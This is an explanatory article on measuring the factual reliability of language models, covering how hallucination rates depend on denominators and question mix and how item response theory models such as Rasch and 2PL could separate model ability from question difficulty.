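# Measuring the factual reliability of language models across question difficulty with item response theory

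## Background: hallucination rates and the idea of item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a set of statistical methods for building and scoring tests. It uses one table of answers to estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Test publishers use it for exams such as the Graduate Record Examination and the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also applied it to language models, treating each model as a test taker.

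Developers and testing firms usually report how often a language model gets facts wrong as a hallucination rate, the percentage of wrong factual answers on a fixed set of questions. Two hallucination rates often can't be compared, because the testers may have counted different things as wrong, divided by different totals, or asked questions of very different difficulty. Careful definitions can solve the first two problems, but accounting for difficulty requires a statistical model, such as the one provided by item response theory (IRT).

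### What counts as a hallucination

To measure factual reliability, we can define a hallucination as a wrong factual answer given as if it were true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example. The company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation by Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and it confidently gave three different wrong titles. When they asked for his birthday, it gave three wrong dates.

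Benchmarks differ in how they treat wrong answers that a model expresses doubt about. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, classes these as errors and counts only false answers stated as fact as hallucinations. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, is stricter. It counts a question as "not attempted" only when the response contains no answer, so a wrong guess expressed with doubt still counts as wrong. Graders can also mark valid answers wrong. Some simply compare the answer with a list of accepted wordings, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer may be missing from the list, so a mark of "wrong" does not prove that the model hallucinated.

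A model's factual reliability also depends on where it gets its facts. It can answer from memory (what it learned in training), search the web first, or work from a document the user supplies. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models in all three conditions. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6 percent from memory, 73.2 percent with search and 62.1 percent when writing from a document. The three tests used different questions, so the gap between the first two scores does not measure what search adds. But every model faced the same questions within each test, and the models ranked differently from test to test, which shows that the conditions require different skills. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, beat the newer Gemini 3 Pro by 5 points on documents but lost to it by 13 points from memory. What follows is mostly about reliability from memory, which is factual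 reliability in the narrow sense.

### Three outcomes, three error rates

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, its model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 52%. An older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%.

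How often does gpt-5-thinking-mini get facts wrong? That depends on the denominator.

| Error rate | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong over all questions | 26/100 = 26% | 75/100 = 75% |
| Wrong over attempted questions | 26/48 = 54% | 75/99 = 76% |
| Wrong over questions not answered correctly | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% |

Dividing the number of wrong answers by all questions gives the chance that someone who asks such a question gets a false answer. Dividing by attempted questions gives the chance that an answer is wrong once the model has given one. Dividing by questions not answered correctly shows how often the model gives a wrong answer, rather than none, when it doesn't give a right one. o4-mini nearly always gives a wrong answer in these cases.

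All three are in use. *KGHaluBench* (2026) divides by all responses. On that benchmark, two small models each answer 38.8 percent of questions correctly but have hallucination rates of 30.0 and 58.7 percent, entirely because one abstains more often. Cheng and colleagues report accuracy over attempted questions, which is one minus the error rate over those questions. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) uses an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones. This equals 2c/(2c + 2i + a) for c correct, i incorrect and a abstained responses, so an abstention adds half as much to the denominator as a wrong answer. On the SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini therefore scores higher, at 30 percent against 24, although it gave fewer correct answers.

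Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by the number of questions not answered correctly, which makes their figures the easiest to misread. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16 percent and a hallucination rate of 26 percent. Per 100 questions, that is 16 right answers and about 22 wrong ones (26 percent of the remaining 84). About 58 percent of its clearly right or wrong answers were therefore wrong, not the 26 percent a reader might assume. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11 percent and a net score (percent right minus percent wrong) of 54, which implies roughly 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Its error rate is therefore about 5 percent of all questions, 7 percent of its clearly right or wrong answers, or 11 percent of the questions it did not answer correctly.

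A hallucination rate means little without its denominator, which can even change which of two models looks better. On the memory test of Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5 mini abstained on about two thirds of the questions and gave wrong answers to about 16 percent of all questions, compared with 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When only attempted questions are counted, GPT-5 mini was wrong half the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 36 percent of the time.

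### The response matrix and the average score

Each of these percentages comes from a table with one row per model and one column per item, where an item is a question together with its answer key. Each cell records the model's result on that item, which for short factual questions is right, wrong or abstained. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, calls this table a response matrix and lists real examples: 48 models by 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice knowledge test, and 19 by 1,792 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions.

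Cells in the matrix are rarely empty by chance. The matrix for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, has 72 models and 1,055 problems but is only 88.8 percent full, because its developers kept adding problems and the older models were tested on only the first 713 or 880. Averaging each model's filled cells therefore compares models on different questions.

Averaging is nonetheless the usual practice, and it has a respectable theory behind it. Classical test theory, which goes back to work by Charles Spearman in 1904, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error:

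X = T + E

Classical test theory treats an observed score as the sum of a true score T and an error, where T is the average score a test taker would get over endlessly many independent sittings of the test. Much follows from this equation, including ways to estimate how much a score would vary from one sitting to the next. Its weakness is that T depends on both the test taker and the test, and the equation doesn't separate the two. An accuracy of 80 percent may come from a strong model on hard questions or a weak one on easy questions. Item difficulty has the same problem, because classical theory measures it by the share of test takers who answer the item correctly, and that share rises when the test takers are stronger.

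A model's score depends partly on which questions the test includes. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that runs AA-Omniscience, removed saturated questions, which had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Most models' net scores fell, although, as Artificial Analysis notes, the models had not become worse. Psychometricians have long known about this problem. Lord's *A Theory of Test Scores and Their Relation to the Trait Measured* (1951) starts from the observation that the peculiarities of a test's items can sharply affect the scores.

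### The Rasch model

IRT starts from the single cell of the matrix instead of the row average. It places test takers and items on one common scale. A test taker's position is its ability, written theta, and an item's position is its difficulty, written b. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(theta - b)))

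When ability equals difficulty, the exponential is 1 and the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent, which is how difficulty is defined in this model. The chance is 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88 percent at two units, and 95 percent at three. The chances are symmetric below difficulty, so a language model whose ability is one unit too low has a 27 percent chance.

The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A chance of 73 percent means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.7 is about 1; a chance of 88 percent means odds of about 7.4 to 1, with a logarithm of 2. Rearranging the Rasch formula gives

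ln(P / (1 - P)) = theta - b

and here the attraction of the model becomes visible. Take two models with abilities theta1 and theta2 and give both the same item. Their logits differ by (theta1 - b) - (theta2 - b), which is theta1 - theta2. The difficulty has dropped out. If the Rasch model holds, the comparison between two test takers comes out the same whichever item the tester picks, and by the same algebra the comparison between two items does not depend on who answers them.

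The same gap in ability can produce very different gaps in percentage scores, depending on how hard the questions are. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues imagine two quiz players, Ken with an ability of 4 and Burt with an ability of 2, and a test divided equally into easy questions (difficulty 0 to 1), medium questions (2 to 3) and hard questions (6 to 7). If every question is placed at the midpoint of its range, the Rasch formula gives Ken 97 percent on the easy questions and Burt 82 percent. Ken gets 82 percent on the medium questions and Burt 38 percent, and on the hard ones they get 8 and 1 percent. Their abilities differ by 2 logits throughout, but their scores differ by about 15, 44 and 6.5 percentage points. Someone who saw only the results on the hard questions might conclude that the two players were about equally good.

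The formula gives the chance of a correct answer, P. The remainder, 1 - P, covers abstentions as well as wrong answers, so it equals a hallucination rate only for a model that always answers. For a model that sometimes abstains, the formula needs an extra component for the model's willingness to guess. The Rasch model also lets items differ only in difficulty, while richer IRT models add discrimination, a floor and a ceiling. The cancellation above is a property of the equation, and whether real answers follow the equation has to be checked for each set of models and items.

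### From school exams to language models

Several people developed these ideas independently in the 1950s and 1960s. Frederic Lord developed his theory at the Educational Testing Service, an American test publisher. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the Rasch model in 1960. In earlier work on reading tests, he had assumed that the number of errors a pupil makes depends on the ratio of the text's difficulty to the pupil's reading ability, so error rates were part of the subject from early on. Allan Birnbaum worked out a broader family of logistic models in chapters of Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 book, *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*, which is also a standard account of classical test theory. The methods became widely used only in the late 1970s and 1980s, when cheap computers made it practical to fit the models.

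Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) believed they were the first to apply item response theory to language technology, in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They chose 90 sentence pairs on which five earlier annotators had all agreed, and 90 harder pairs on which only four of the five had. About 1,000 crowd workers labeled each set. The researchers discarded the items that did not fit, keeping 124 of the 180, and scored a neural network on the resulting scale, where zero is the average crowd worker and the unit is one standard deviation.

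On contradictions, the network's accuracy fell from 87.9 percent on the easier pairs to 78.9 percent on the harder ones, while its estimated ability rose from 1.54 to 1.78. On neutral pairs, accuracy fell from 88 to 83 percent and estimated ability barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.44. On the easy pairs where one sentence follows from the other, the network was 96.5 percent accurate but still slightly below the average worker, because nearly everybody gets those right. The result is encouraging but limited, since it concerns a single network. Lalor and colleagues also calibrated the easy and hard sets separately, so the match in ability depends on the two pools of workers having been about equally good.

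The researchers in that study estimated difficulty from people's answers. Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) instead fitted IRT models to answers from 161 systems on 11,873 items of SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which the system works from a supplied passage. This gave them some 1.9 million answers. When fitted to nine-tenths of the answers, the IRT models predicted the rest better than ordinary logistic regression did. Rodriguez and colleagues also ranked the systems on separate small samples of questions. Rankings by IRT ability agreed with each other more closely than rankings by accuracy did, with the largest benefit in the smallest samples, though the researchers call the gain in reliability modest.

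Item response theory was developed for human test takers, but there seems to be good reason to try it on language models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same textbook, reports that the Rasch model and the model most closely related to it fit AI benchmark data well. It attributes this to the form of the data, since right and wrong answers to items of varying difficulty look alike whether people or software produced them. The good fit does not establish what the estimated ability represents, and the chapter lists defining such traits for AI among the unsolved problems.

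Neither of the early studies tested facts recalled from memory, where item response theory could help in three ways. First, it could separate a model's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The estimated ability should stay the same when a tester swaps easy questions for hard ones, even though the error rate jumps, but this needs to be checked. Second, it could put SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience on a shared scale, so that results on entirely different questions could be compared. Something has to link the two scales, however, and it is not obvious what. Third, it might predict how often a model will be wrong about the long tail, the very many facts that are each rarely written about and rarely asked about. OpenAI gives the example of a pet's birthday, which no general pattern in the training text can reveal. It is unclear whether a model's answers to benchmark questions can be used to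 predict its error rate on such facts.

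## How the choice of questions changes a hallucination rate

A headline hallucination rate is an average, so it depends on how many easy and hard questions went into it. Suppose a tester sorts the questions into groups by difficulty. If w1, w2 and so on are the shares of the groups in the test, and e1, e2 and so on are a model's error rates within them, the model's error rate over all questions is

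H = w1 × e1 + w2 × e2 + ...

The shares make up the question mix. The tester chooses them, and changing them can change H substantially even when the model stays the same.

### When the better model looks worse

Two hypothetical models, A and B, answer every question. A gets 12 percent of easy questions and 73 percent of hard questions wrong, while B gets 27 and 88 percent wrong, so A is better on both. One tester gives A a test with 20 percent easy and 80 percent hard questions, and another gives B a test with 90 percent easy and 10 percent hard questions.

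A: 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 73 = 60.8 percent

B: 0.9 × 27 + 0.1 × 88 = 33.1 percent

The published rates would be 61 and 33 percent, and the better model would look almost twice as unreliable as the other. Testing both models on both sets of questions would make the mistake obvious.

| | 20% easy, 80% hard | 90% easy, 10% hard |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 61% wrong | 18% wrong |
| Model B | 76% wrong | 33% wrong |

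When both models take the same test, A's error rate is 15 percentage points lower than B's, whichever test it is. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and a less extreme difference between tests can also produce it. Each extra percentage point of hard questions adds 0.61 percentage points to either model's error rate, so A looks worse once its test has about 25 percentage points more hard questions than B's.

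The numbers in this example come from the Rasch model, with abilities of 1 for model A and 0 for model B, and difficulties of -1 for the easy questions and 2 for the hard ones. A tester who knew those difficulties could calculate the one-logit gap between the models from the two published rates, even though the models were given different tests.

Giving every model the same questions keeps the mix of easy and hard questions constant only if the tester calculates the error rate over all questions. If the tester counts only attempted questions, each model changes the mix by abstaining. Suppose model A takes the harder test and declines half of the hard questions at random. Of every 60 questions it attempts, 40 are now hard, and its error rate over attempted questions falls from 61 to 53 percent, although its knowledge has not changed.

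The effect can be much larger in practice. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, tests models on Google's 1,000-question revision of SimpleQA. Its page *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2 percent. A comparison over attempted questions would have used the roughly 180 questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted and the roughly 980 that Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding an instruction to guess, and the average share of declined questions fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent among the models it tested again. It now publishes the share of all questions that each model answers correctly. This compares the models on the same questions, but the benchmark no longer measures whether they abstain sensibly.

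According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without search, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

### How benchmark makers set the mix

Few benchmark makers choose a question mix directly. It usually follows from the way they collect questions.

One common method is to keep only questions that some model gets wrong. OpenAI collected the SimpleQA questions from human workers and selected ones that were difficult for GPT-4. Google later revised the dataset by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting errors in the answer key. According to Epoch AI, Google also partially filtered the questions for difficulty against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

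The two imaginary models show how much filtering the questions can raise an error rate. If we start with 900 easy and 100 hard questions and keep only those that model B gets wrong, about 243 easy and 88 hard questions remain. The share of hard questions rises from 10 to 27 percent, and A's error rate rises from 18 to 28 percent. Filtering the remaining questions with another model of B's ability raises the hard share to 54 percent and A's error rate to 45 percent. A's error rate rises only because hard questions make up more of the set. The calculation assumes that the models' mistakes are unrelated among the easy questions and among the hard ones. If A resembles the models used as filters, for example because it learned from similar data, its error rate will rise further.

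A filter of this kind doesn't guarantee a hard test, because questions that an earlier model got wrong may be easy for later models.

An AI agent wrote the questions in AA-Omniscience from authoritative sources. Artificial Analysis publishes some of them and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the firm found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. Two large sets of questions from the same process can evidently be almost interchangeable. Large differences between benchmarks are therefore unlikely to come from chance in which questions were sampled, and more likely to come from how the makers select and write them.

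Other benchmark makers rank entities (the people, places or things that questions are about) by some measure of popularity and take a set number from each level. The choice of measure affects which entities count as popular. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) compared page views on the English and Chinese Wikipedias and found a correlation of 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for car models. For natural disasters it was only 0.16, so a disaster that is famous among English readers may be obscure among Chinese ones.

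A benchmark maker can also take questions from users. Natural Questions, an older benchmark, contains queries from a web search log. If the log is representative, each topic appears as often as people ask about it, so the error rate is a reasonable estimate of how often they would be misled. But people may ask a chatbot different questions than they type into a search engine, and a sample of queries contains few questions on any one rare fact. Asking people to invent questions doesn't fix that shortage. Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026) observe in *CommonWhy* that questions written by crowd workers tend to concentrate on popular entities, which training data also covers well.

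Most entries in a large database are obscure, so sampling from it at random instead produces questions mostly about little-known subjects. *KGHaluBench* uses random entities from Wikidata, a free database of about 118 million entities and the facts that link them. The sample isn't purely random, however, because the procedure favours less common types of entity, such as paintings, and drops any entity without three usable facts or a full set of popularity statistics.

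Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, built their benchmark from random Wikipedia articles. They kept those with at least 2,000 characters and ten Wikidata statements, then had a language model remove ambiguous and uninformative subjects. Of the resulting 10,000 entities, 62 percent have fewer than 20 Wikidata statements and only 5 percent have 50 or more. Most of the benchmark is therefore about obscure entities, though the minimum length excludes the most obscure.

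Giordano and Razniewski also invented 100 entities, such as the "Valdora Strait", so any fact a model states about them is an error. GPT-5.4 supplied facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. A tester could raise any of these models' hallucination rates by adding more such questions.

### The same models on different benchmarks

Published scores vary about as much as these differences in method would suggest. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4 percent of questions correctly on the FACTS Leaderboard's memory test, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, and 56 percent on the first version of AA-Omniscience, according to Artificial Analysis. It therefore did not answer correctly 24 percent of the questions on one test of factual memory and 44 percent on the other.

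GPT-5 scored 55.8 percent on the same FACTS test. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists the reasoning version of GPT-5 at 55 percent right and 40 percent wrong on SimpleQA. The two tests seem to be about equally hard for GPT-5, if it abstained about as often on both.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to one of Anthropic's earlier system cards, gives an accuracy of 41 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult human-written questions. The table also includes results from tests in which the model writes a description or a list of facts and each fact is checked.

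| Model | Short questions, correct answers | Open-ended requests, stated facts with support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% on SimpleQA; 56% on the FACTS memory test | 55% (rivers) to 67% (cars) in RiDiC |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% on the FACTS memory test; 56% on AA-Omniscience v1 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% on 100Q-Hard | 58% in Beyond Questions |

The two columns measure different things. In the open-ended tests, the model's own output largely determines which facts are checked, and an unsupported statement may still be true. Graders and settings also differ between benchmarks, so the question mix can't account for all of the spread.

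Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero when the benchmark launched. In 2026, the top score on the original questions rose to 33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and then to 44 with GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54 on version 1.1. The rise reflects real progress, because version 1.1 removed saturated questions, which lowered most scores.

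Claude Fable 5.1 is an exception to that last pattern. Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 43 on the old questions and 46 on the new ones, and its accuracy went from 67 to 68 percent. Differences this small could come from running the test again. Still, if most models lose points and one gains a few, a tester can't convert old scores into new ones by subtracting a constant.

### Popular and obscure subjects

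Popularity is the most common stand-in for difficulty, because a model is more likely to get a fact right if the fact appeared often in its training data. The evidence for this is strong in small models. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested LLaMA-3-8B on 12,293 prompts made from Wikidata facts, such as a person's place of birth, and grouped the subjects by monthly Wikipedia page views. The model completed 5 percent of the prompts correctly in the least popular group and 52 percent in the most popular.

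The kind of error also changed with the subject's popularity. Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the model's computation and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant the wrong answer came from something the model had associated with the subject, as when it places Barack Obama's birth in Chicago. Such errors made up about 1% of the mistakes on the least popular subjects and about 29% on the most popular.

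Hallucination detectors that read a model's internal states had an AUC (the chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing) of 0.86 to 0.93 when the errors had little to do with the subject. The AUC was only 0.48 to 0.69 when the errors came from an association with the subject. A benchmark full of obscure subjects would make these detectors look better than they are on popular ones.

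Braslavski and colleagues tested a much stronger model, GPT-5, alongside two small ones. Their dataset, RiDiC, has 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They ranked the entities in each class by their English Wikipedia page views in 2024 and divided them into three tiers, each with a third of the views. Views are so concentrated that the 81 most popular rivers, 0.2 percent of those with an English page, make up the whole top tier. The researchers asked each model to write about every entity, split the text into 25 to 30 facts and had another language model check them against Wikipedia.

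| GPT-5, share of facts with support | Well-known | Middling | Obscure | All 1,000 entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Natural disasters | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Car models | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The last column shows a small real example of the reversal between models A and B. GPT-5 did at least as well on disasters as on cars in every tier, yet its overall score for disasters is slightly lower. The disaster set contains only 20 well-known and 92 middling entities, compared with 100 and 200 in the car set.

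The size of the popularity gap is less certain than its direction. These scores come from checking each fact against the entity's own Wikipedia page, and short pages on obscure entities leave out many true facts. When the checker also had Wikipedia search results, the gap between well-known and obscure entities shrank by nearly half (for rivers, from 0.24 to 0.13). Most of that change came from lower scores on well-known entities, perhaps because the extra passages made the checker less accurate.

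In a cruder test that used no checking model, Braslavski and colleagues compared the river lengths in the answers with those in Wikidata. GPT-5's average error was 10 percent of the listed length for well-known rivers, 4 percent for moderately well-known ones and 17 percent for obscure ones. For Llama-3-8B, the error rose from 7 to 63 percent. Wikidata also contains mistakes (it listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia had 156), but they are unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

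In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski took 200 entities from each of three popularity groups, with popularity measured by number of Wikidata statements, and prompted the models to list every fact they could about each one. Precision is the share of a model's listed facts that a collection of web pages supports, and recall is the share of the facts in that collection that the model lists.

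| | Low popularity | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4, precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |

GPT-5.4 recalled more about popular entities, but a larger share of its statements about them lacked support. With 500 sampled facts per group, the 7-point fall in the share of supported statements is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce, so the true fall may be smaller. The fall could also plausibly come from the prompt, which suggested 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. A model that lists 80 facts about a famous person will soon get to minor ones, so GPT-5.4 may in effect have been answering harder questions about the famous entities.

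In another experiment, Giordano and Razniewski kept the same subjects but restricted GPT-5.4 to a fixed list of types of facts. Its precision rose from 55 to 77 percent, and its recall fell by half. This supports the view that a subject's popularity is a poor guide to the difficulty of a particular fact about it.

Low precision is also a poor measure of hallucination. In the main experiment, the web pages contradicted only 4.7 percent of GPT-5.4's statements. They neither confirmed nor contradicted another 28 percent, and some of those statements were surely true.

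### A difficulty-weighted score

A tester can try to correct the overall score for difficulty instead of reporting separate groups. *KGHaluBench* does this because its questions change from run to run, so one model may get a harder set than another. Each question asks for an overview of an entity and three facts about it. A model earns a point for each correct fact, one point if it abstains, and none if it describes the wrong thing entirely. Its accuracy is the percentage of possible points it earns.

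The correction starts with two numbers for every question. Popularity combines seven statistics, including page views, links and the length of the Wikipedia article, with a weight for the type of entity. Complexity reflects how hard the three requested facts are to recall; an album's record label, for instance, is usually harder than its artist. The researchers set the weights using the answers of 34 models to 1,500 questions each. They then calculate difficulty as

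difficulty = 1 / (1 + exp(-α × (complexity - popularity)))

where α controls the steepness of the curve. A question whose complexity equals its popularity has a difficulty of 0.5. Finally, they multiply a model's accuracy by the difficulty of its questions divided by the average difficulty over all runs. If a run has a difficulty of 0.55 and the average is 0.50, an accuracy of 40 percent becomes 44 percent.

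The correction hardly changes the results. Across 25 models with ten runs each, it lowered average accuracy from 45.30 to 45.25 percent and the typical spread between a model's runs from 2.57 to 2.45 percentage points. The difficulty estimates are only moderately good, with a rank correlation of -0.40 with actual question scores.

GPT-5 comes first in the corrected ranking with 65.60 percent, followed by Grok 4 with 63.66 and GPT-4.1 with 63.60. The paper gives no uncorrected accuracy for individual models, so we can't tell whether the correction changed the rank of any of the 25. It probably didn't change many, because each model answered 1,500 random questions, and over that many the average difficulty should be nearly the same for every model. Near ties such as Grok 4 and GPT-4.1 could have swapped places, but a gap of 0.06 points means little.

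The formula looks like the Rasch model, and the researchers say that item response theory inspired it. They chose an S-shaped curve because it separates questions best in the middle of the range, where most of them lie. But the Rasch curve compares a language model's ability with a question's difficulty, while the *KGHaluBench* curve compares two properties of the question to produce a difficulty score. It has no term for the language model's ability, and the researchers don't fit it to the response matrix to see how well it predicts individual answers.

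A correction that ignores ability has to treat strong and weak models alike. Models A and B answer 81.9 and 66.9 percent of questions correctly on the 90/10 test, but 39.2 and 24.2 percent on the 20/80 test. Converting the second score back to the first takes a multiplier of 2.1 for A and 2.8 for B, so no single factor works for both. Multiplication can also produce impossible results. For example, a model with an accuracy of 95 percent on questions 10 percent harder than average would get a corrected accuracy of 104.5 percent.

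### Reweighting to a fixed mix

A simpler remedy is to publish the error rate for each difficulty group, then calculate every model's overall rate using the same share of questions from each group. Epidemiologists make a similar adjustment for age when they compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations. With equal shares of easy and hard questions, model A has an error rate of 42.5 percent and model B 57.5 percent, regardless of the tests originally used.

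Each of RiDiC's tiers accounts for a third of the page views, so weighting the tiers equally approximates the interests of Wikipedia readers. With equal weights, GPT-5's score rises from 0.55 to 0.62 for rivers, from 0.67 to 0.71 for cars and from 0.66 to 0.79 for disasters, so it scores clearly higher on disasters than on cars. The share of unsupported facts about disasters falls from 34 to 21 percent. Someone who cares mostly about obscure subjects would need different weights, which they can apply when group rates are published.

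This takes little effort and is easy to understand, and benchmark makers should do it more often. But it is reliable only if the groups are large enough. In the reweighted disaster score, 20 well-known disasters carry a third of the weight, so a few unusual ones could shift the result noticeably.

Reweighting also doesn't settle which mix of questions to use, and that choice sometimes determines which model ranks first. On questions about disasters, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.74 for well-known entities and 0.42 for obscure ones, while Llama-3-8B scored 0.72 and 0.43. The differences between the models are tiny, but if each had a larger lead on one group, a tester could put either model first by choosing the weights.

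The most serious weakness is that the groups have to mean the same thing on every test. Suppose one tester's hard questions have a difficulty of 2 on the Rasch scale and another's have a difficulty of 3. Model A gets 73 percent of the first set wrong and 88 percent of the second, while model B gets 88 percent of the first set wrong. If A takes the second test and B takes the first, they will look equally good on "hard" questions, and no choice of weights will show that A is better. Popularity tiers don't solve this, since facts about a famous subject can be very obscure. The tester needs a difficulty for each question on a scale that both tests share, whichever models took them.

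## Estimating ability and difficulty from the same answers

For the imaginary models A and B, we chose the abilities (1 and 0) and the difficulties (-1 for easy questions, 2 for hard ones) and calculated the error rates from them. A real tester has to estimate both the abilities and the difficulties from a single table of answers.

### The same gap at both difficulties

Converting the two models' success rates to logits shows why this is possible.

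| | Easy questions | In logits | Hard questions | In logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% correct | 2 | 27% correct | -1 |
| Model B | 73% correct | 1 | 12% correct | -2 |

A leads by one logit on both the easy and the hard questions. Its lead in percentage points is also the same on both, but only because the example is symmetrical. The hard questions are three logits harder than the easy ones for both models. These constant gaps illustrate separation in the Rasch model, which means that difficulty cancels out of any comparison between models and ability cancels out of any comparison between questions.

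Now suppose A answers only hard questions and B only easy ones. Their logits are -1 and 1, so A looks two logits worse. If another model has answered both kinds and scored three logits lower on the hard questions, we can add three to A's logit, which puts A one logit ahead of B. Without such overlap, we cannot distinguish a strong model on hard questions from a weak model on easy ones.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) applies the same cancellation to cultural knowledge. The researchers ask language models the same multiple-choice questions in several languages. They then subtract a model's log-odds on a question in one language from its log-odds on that question in another, which cancels the question's difficulty and leaves only the difference between languages. This works only if translation doesn't change a question's difficulty, which the researchers have to assume.

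### Discrimination, floor and ceiling

In the Rasch model every question separates strong from weak models equally sharply. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, gives each question its own discrimination, a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(-a × (theta - b)))

If a question has a discrimination of 2, a model whose ability is one logit above the question's difficulty answers correctly 88 percent of the time, and a model one logit below does so 12 percent of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the rates are 62 and 38 percent. A factual question might have high discrimination if its answer appears in sources that better models learn from more reliably, and low discrimination if its wording is vague, so that success depends on how a model happens to interpret it.

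The three-parameter model, or 3PL, adds a floor, c:

P(correct) = c + (1 - c) / (1 + exp(-a × (theta - b)))

The floor is the chance that a model with no relevant knowledge answers correctly. If a question asks for the year a village church was built, a blind guess almost never succeeds, so the floor is close to zero. Some open questions have a higher floor, such as "Which country was she born in?", which is fairly easy to guess from a surname. On a question with four options, the floor should be near 0.25, though it will be higher if some options are absurd and lower if one wrong option is especially tempting. A floor also changes the meaning of difficulty, since a model whose ability equals the difficulty b succeeds with probability (1 + c)/2 rather than 1/2, where c is the floor. For a floor of 0.25, that probability is 62.5 percent.

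The four-parameter model, or 4PL, adds a ceiling, d:

P(correct) = c + (d - c) / (1 + exp(-a × (theta - b)))

M. A. Barton and Frederic Lord wrote about such a ceiling in 1981. For a factual question, it allows for a model that can answer correctly but still loses the point, for example because the answer key doesn't include its wording. With a ceiling of 0.95, even an extremely able model would fail one time in twenty.

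The extra parameters make the curves more realistic, but they also complicate comparisons. Under the 2PL, A's lead over B in logits is a × (theta1 - theta2), which varies with the question's discrimination. The order of difficulty can also change with ability. Suppose one question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, and another has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 0.5. A model of ability -2 gets the first right 2 percent of the time and the second 22 percent, while a model of ability 2 gets the first right 98 percent of the time and the second 68 percent. The question with the higher difficulty parameter is therefore easier for the weaker model. The order of the models can't change in this way, because the 2PL still gives the abler model a better chance on every question, as *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out.

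The floor is especially hard to estimate. Models of ability 0, 1 and 2 answer a Rasch question of difficulty 0 correctly 50, 73 and 88 percent of the time. A question with difficulty 0.56, discrimination 1.18 and a floor of 0.25 gives almost the same results, 51, 72 and 88 percent. Telling the two questions apart requires much weaker models, such as one of ability -3, which would answer the first correctly 5 percent of the time and the second 26 percent. If the table has no such models, small chance variations in the answers can greatly change the estimates of both the floor and the difficulty. Wainer (1981), in *Some Standard Errors in Item Response Theory*, calculated that estimating the floor by maximum likelihood can make the difficulty estimates much less accurate. A tester can avoid this by setting the floor in advance, at zero for open questions or 0.25 for questions with four options.

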